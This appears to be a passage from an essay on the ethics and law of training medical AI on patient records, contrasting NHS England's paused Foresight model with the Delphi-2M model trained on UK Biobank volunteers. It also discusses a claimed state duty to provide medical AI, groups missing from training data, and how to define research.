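Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the national version of Foresight on coded records of about 57 million people in England, working inside NHS England's secure environment. The data contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to auto-complete for medical timelines. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but, according to NHS England, never had access to the data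 or the model.

The project was publicised as having a much broader purpose than its official one. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a register of data uses, describes a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic" and contrasts it with earlier models that each answered one question, such as the risk of death on admission to hospital. The team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), also state that the data were available only for research related to COVID-19. But the publicity in May 2025 was about predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses and moving the NHS towards prevention. Both descriptions could be accurate, since COVID-19 affects the heart, but someone who read only the publicity would not have expected a COVID-19 project.

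The limit mattered because some of the data came from family doctors' coded records, which the health secretary directed the NHS to collect in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes. According to NHS England's notice about the collection, the leaders of the Joint GP IT Committee had asked for it, to meet the demand for data during the pandemic. The committee represents the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which both later objected to Foresight.

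The training data included patients who had registered a national opt-out, because that opt-out covers confidential information that identifies a patient, and NHS England regarded the records as de-identified. NHS England also maintained that data protection law did not apply, DESIblitz reported. That position is hard to defend because the records followed individuals across several datasets, and under UK law coded records normally remain personal data for an organisation that can link them back to people. According to ZME Science, opting out at a family doctor's practice kept patients' GP records out of the training data, but not records of their hospital visits or vaccinations.

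In May 2025, the Joint GP IT Committee wrote to NHS England to question whether a project to train an AI model on data collected for COVID-19 research was lawful. The committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the project, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. Family doctors are legally responsible for the records they hold, and nobody had told their representatives that the data would be used this way. In June, RCGP (2025) reported that the committee had asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England paused the project.

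The British Medical Association fully supported extending OpenSAFELY beyond COVID-19, according to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, although OpenSAFELY also lets researchers study GP records without asking each patient. The doctors were therefore not objecting to large-scale research as such. OpenSAFELY had kept researchers away from the raw records and published the code they ran, and the doctors' organisations knew about the extension. This suggests that an honest account of the purpose mattered to them at least as much as individual consent.

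The team published a preprint about Foresight in August 2026. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is hostile to the people involved, quotes the preprint as reporting that before the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and measured their predictions of COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to export the predictions from the secure environment. NHS England nevertheless says on its page that the model has "significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". Without released results, outsiders cannot judge whether the model predicts anything better than existing methods.

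The Information Commissioner's Office doesn't seem to have settled the dispute in public. According to the campaign group medConfidential, the regulator found that NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, was responsible for the data, which removed the basis of the complaint. The group reported later in 2026 that the project was still paused, and in November that the team had not submitted it for approval.

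In February 2026, the government issued directions that allow approved studies to use the same GP data, but only from people who have consented, according to NHS England. Foresight would not qualify because it used almost everyone's data.

Foresight is not known to have harmed any patient, and its data stayed in the secure environment, so it did well on the protection that Vayena and Tasioulas care most about. It did much worse on Tasioulas's condition that researchers be fully open about how they use data, and the lack of openness alone was enough to stop it.

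### Delphi-2M, trained on volunteers

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduced Delphi-2M, another large model that predicts a person's next diagnoses from earlier ones. Its developers trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, who had given broad consent to health research. They then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark, where researchers can use national registers without individual consent.

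| | Foresight, national version | Delphi-2M |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | About 57 million | About 400,000 |
| Main data | Hospital, vaccination and GP records, 2018–2023 | Lifetime diagnoses, with sex, weight, smoking and drinking |
| Legal route | Pandemic directions, without consent | Volunteers' broad consent |
| Published results | None released from the secure environment | Average AUC of about 0.76 in UK Biobank and 0.67 in Denmark |
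| Position in late 2026 | Paused | Published |

The AUC of 0.76, an average over more than 1,000 diseases, means that of two people of the same sex and similar age, the model gave the higher risk to the one who developed the disease about three times out of four. A version trained entirely on artificial patients generated by the first model reached 0.74. Synthetic records may therefore be a better substitute for real ones in a broad model of common diseases than they would be for the cancer team's rare pattern.

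Differences between the two health systems may explain part of the drop in Denmark, and who volunteered for UK Biobank may explain another part. Its participants are healthier and richer than average, and all had survived to recruitment, mostly at ages 40 to 69. The model also learned patterns in how conditions were recorded. It predicted a higher risk of conditions usually recorded in hospitals for people who had other hospital records, whether or not they were more likely to have those conditions.

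More complete records would help with that problem, though they wouldn't add people who never volunteered. UK Biobank (2026) expects the GP data it can now receive to double the number of recorded cases of some conditions, including dementia and depression.

Most of the volunteers consented between 2006 and 2010, long before anyone built models like this. They can tell UK Biobank to stop using their data, but this does not remove it from models that researchers have already trained.

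### Whether states must provide medical AI

If a model such as Delphi-2M improved care, a state might have a duty to provide it. Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, argue that states could have such a duty for some medical AI. They rely mainly on the covenant's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health", and build on an argument by the legal scholar Calvin Ho, who also appeals to the right to science. Two of the five authors, Savulescu and Porsdam Mann, also helped develop the argument from easy rescue.

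Their reasoning starts from the word "attainable". As technology improves, health systems can attain more, so the standard that states owe their people rises too. Vaccines were once new, and states now have a duty to provide the common ones. AI could raise the standard in the same way, either by making existing care much more efficient or by doing something that nothing else can, such as tailoring treatment to a patient's genes.

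Prince and colleagues conclude from this that states must not restrict useful medical AI unnecessarily and must pay for it when they reasonably can. The right covers a class of technology rather than a specific product, much as people may have a right to antibiotics but not to a particular brand. Their example is software from Singapore that uses scans to grade spinal narrowing, which can cause severe pain. If a rural area has no radiologist and the tool is affordable, the state ought to provide it, along with the scanner and trained staff.

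They make these duties conditional in their section on balancing. A state must weigh the benefits of a system against its cost, its risks to privacy and its effects on people who are already worse off. It may decide that clean water or ordinary clinics should come first, but it may not exclude useful AI by looking only at the risks. They accept that a slight loss of quality could be justified if many more people got care. They want genuine democratic deliberation to settle such trade-offs.

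The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which applies to most medical AI alongside the AI Act, requires manufacturers to show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. Prince and colleagues criticize the AI Act for addressing only risks and giving benefits "no" weight, but their criticism doesn't account for this requirement. The two laws together may still be too burdensome, but European regulation as a whole does take benefits to patients into account.

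Prince and colleagues also consider several objections. AI may be biased or hard to explain, telemedicine may bypass people with poor internet access, and hospitals may use the time AI saves to rush more patients through. Remote communities could end up with software instead of doctors, while cities keep theirs. Prince and colleagues answer that these are mostly problems of regulation, and that the duty arises only when AI improves care overall. But if regulation is what prevents the harm, it is hard to decide which rules are unnecessary, and they do not explain how to do so.

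Their evidence is stronger on AI's accuracy than on patients' health. They cite a 2020 study of breast screening in which AI reduced false alarms by 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 2.7 to 9.4 points. Their figure of $60 billion to $120 billion in annual American savings is a projection. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found that, among the medical models it compared, only the smaller ones built on health records were trained on treatments together with patients' later outcomes. Developers probably need more of that information to build a model that predicts which treatment will work, which is a reason to let them use records.

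Still, a duty to provide AI does not give a state the right to take patients' data for it, since the state could meet the duty by buying a model trained on volunteers' data. Prince and colleagues accept that the claim to AI may bring new privacy risks, but they do not argue that patients must supply their records without being asked. Their argument would support such a requirement only if models trained with patients' consent left too many people without the benefit.

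### People missing from the training data

Existing models often leave out children. Hua and colleagues examined 181 public collections of medical images in 2025 and found that children made up just under 1% of the data. They also found that chest X-ray models trained on adults raised more false alarms in younger children. A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a healthy child's X-ray can look like that of an adult with an enlarged heart.

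Programs that detect skin cancer can also be less accurate on dark skin. In a 2022 study, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three such programs on 656 images from patients with a range of skin tones. One had been trained on images that included very few dark-skinned patients. Its AUC was 0.72 for the lightest skin and 0.57 for the darkest, which is not much better than guessing. Further training on the diverse images closed the gap, which suggests that the missing data caused much of it.

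An average can hide such failures. If a model is right for 60% of patients in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and for 95% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 94.65%. Developers seldom publish enough detail to reveal this. Van Kessel and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices approved in the United States, which found that the race or ethnicity of the people studied was reported for only 3.6% of the devices, and their ages for fewer than 20%.

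Some of these gaps result from efforts to protect people. Researchers leave out children because children can't consent for themselves. Hospitals remove rare diagnoses that could identify someone, and American de-identification rules merge all ages over 89 into one category. Deleting ethnicity also protects patients, but it prevents anyone from checking whether the model works equally well for every ethnic group. The EU's AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

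Exclusion meant to protect privacy can therefore deny people the benefit of research. This is clearest when someone else makes the choice. A patient who opts out has decided for herself, although her decision may also disadvantage people like her. If the hospital group removed every psychiatric patient from the cancer data for their own protection, those patients would get a less reliable test without having been asked. Armoundas and Loscalzo note that the Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to weigh the harms of both excluding and including vulnerable people. The hospital group could often include such patients under stronger security. If it couldn't, it could at least test the model on them so that doctors know when not to rely on it.

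Van Kessel and colleagues point out that communities mistreated by medical institutions may exercise a right not to be included in the data. Adding more records also cannot correct systematic errors in them. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* suggested that Foresight's national data would allow unbiased predictions. But if doctors had dismissed one group's chest pain for years, the data would show less heart disease in that group, and a model trained on all 57 million people would reproduce the mistake.

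### When building a product counts as research

A company that wants patient records for an AI product will usually call the work research, because the law sets looser rules for research. Under the GDPR, for example, research can justify reusing data for a new purpose and keeping it longer.

European law defines research broadly. An introductory recital in the GDPR includes technological development and privately funded work in its definition. The European Health Data Space also allows commercial research, as van Kessel and colleagues note, but the work must aim to benefit the people who will use the results, such as patients and health professionals. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial.

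Others would define research more narrowly. In 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor described it as work that aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly to serve private interests. American rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital that trains a model only to predict how many beds it will need next week is usually managing its own services rather than doing research, even if it uses the same methods as a university.

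One project can include both research and work that is not research. A company that tests whether blood results can reveal pancreatic cancer early is clearly doing research, even if it hopes to make money. Fitting the finished model into hospital software is closer to engineering. Training the model further on every new customer's patients, mainly to stay ahead of competitors, is hard to call research if nobody outside the company learns anything. Trade secrecy makes this harder to judge, because the company may hide what was in its training data or how the model works.

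The right to science covers the applications of scientific progress as well as the discoveries, so patients can have a claim to a useful product even if the last stage of building it was not research. But the legal exemptions for research are based on the expectation that other people will be able to learn from the work. If the cancer company wants to use the records under those exemptions, the hospital group could require it to publish how it tested the model and what the results were, including those for patients whose cancers the model missed.
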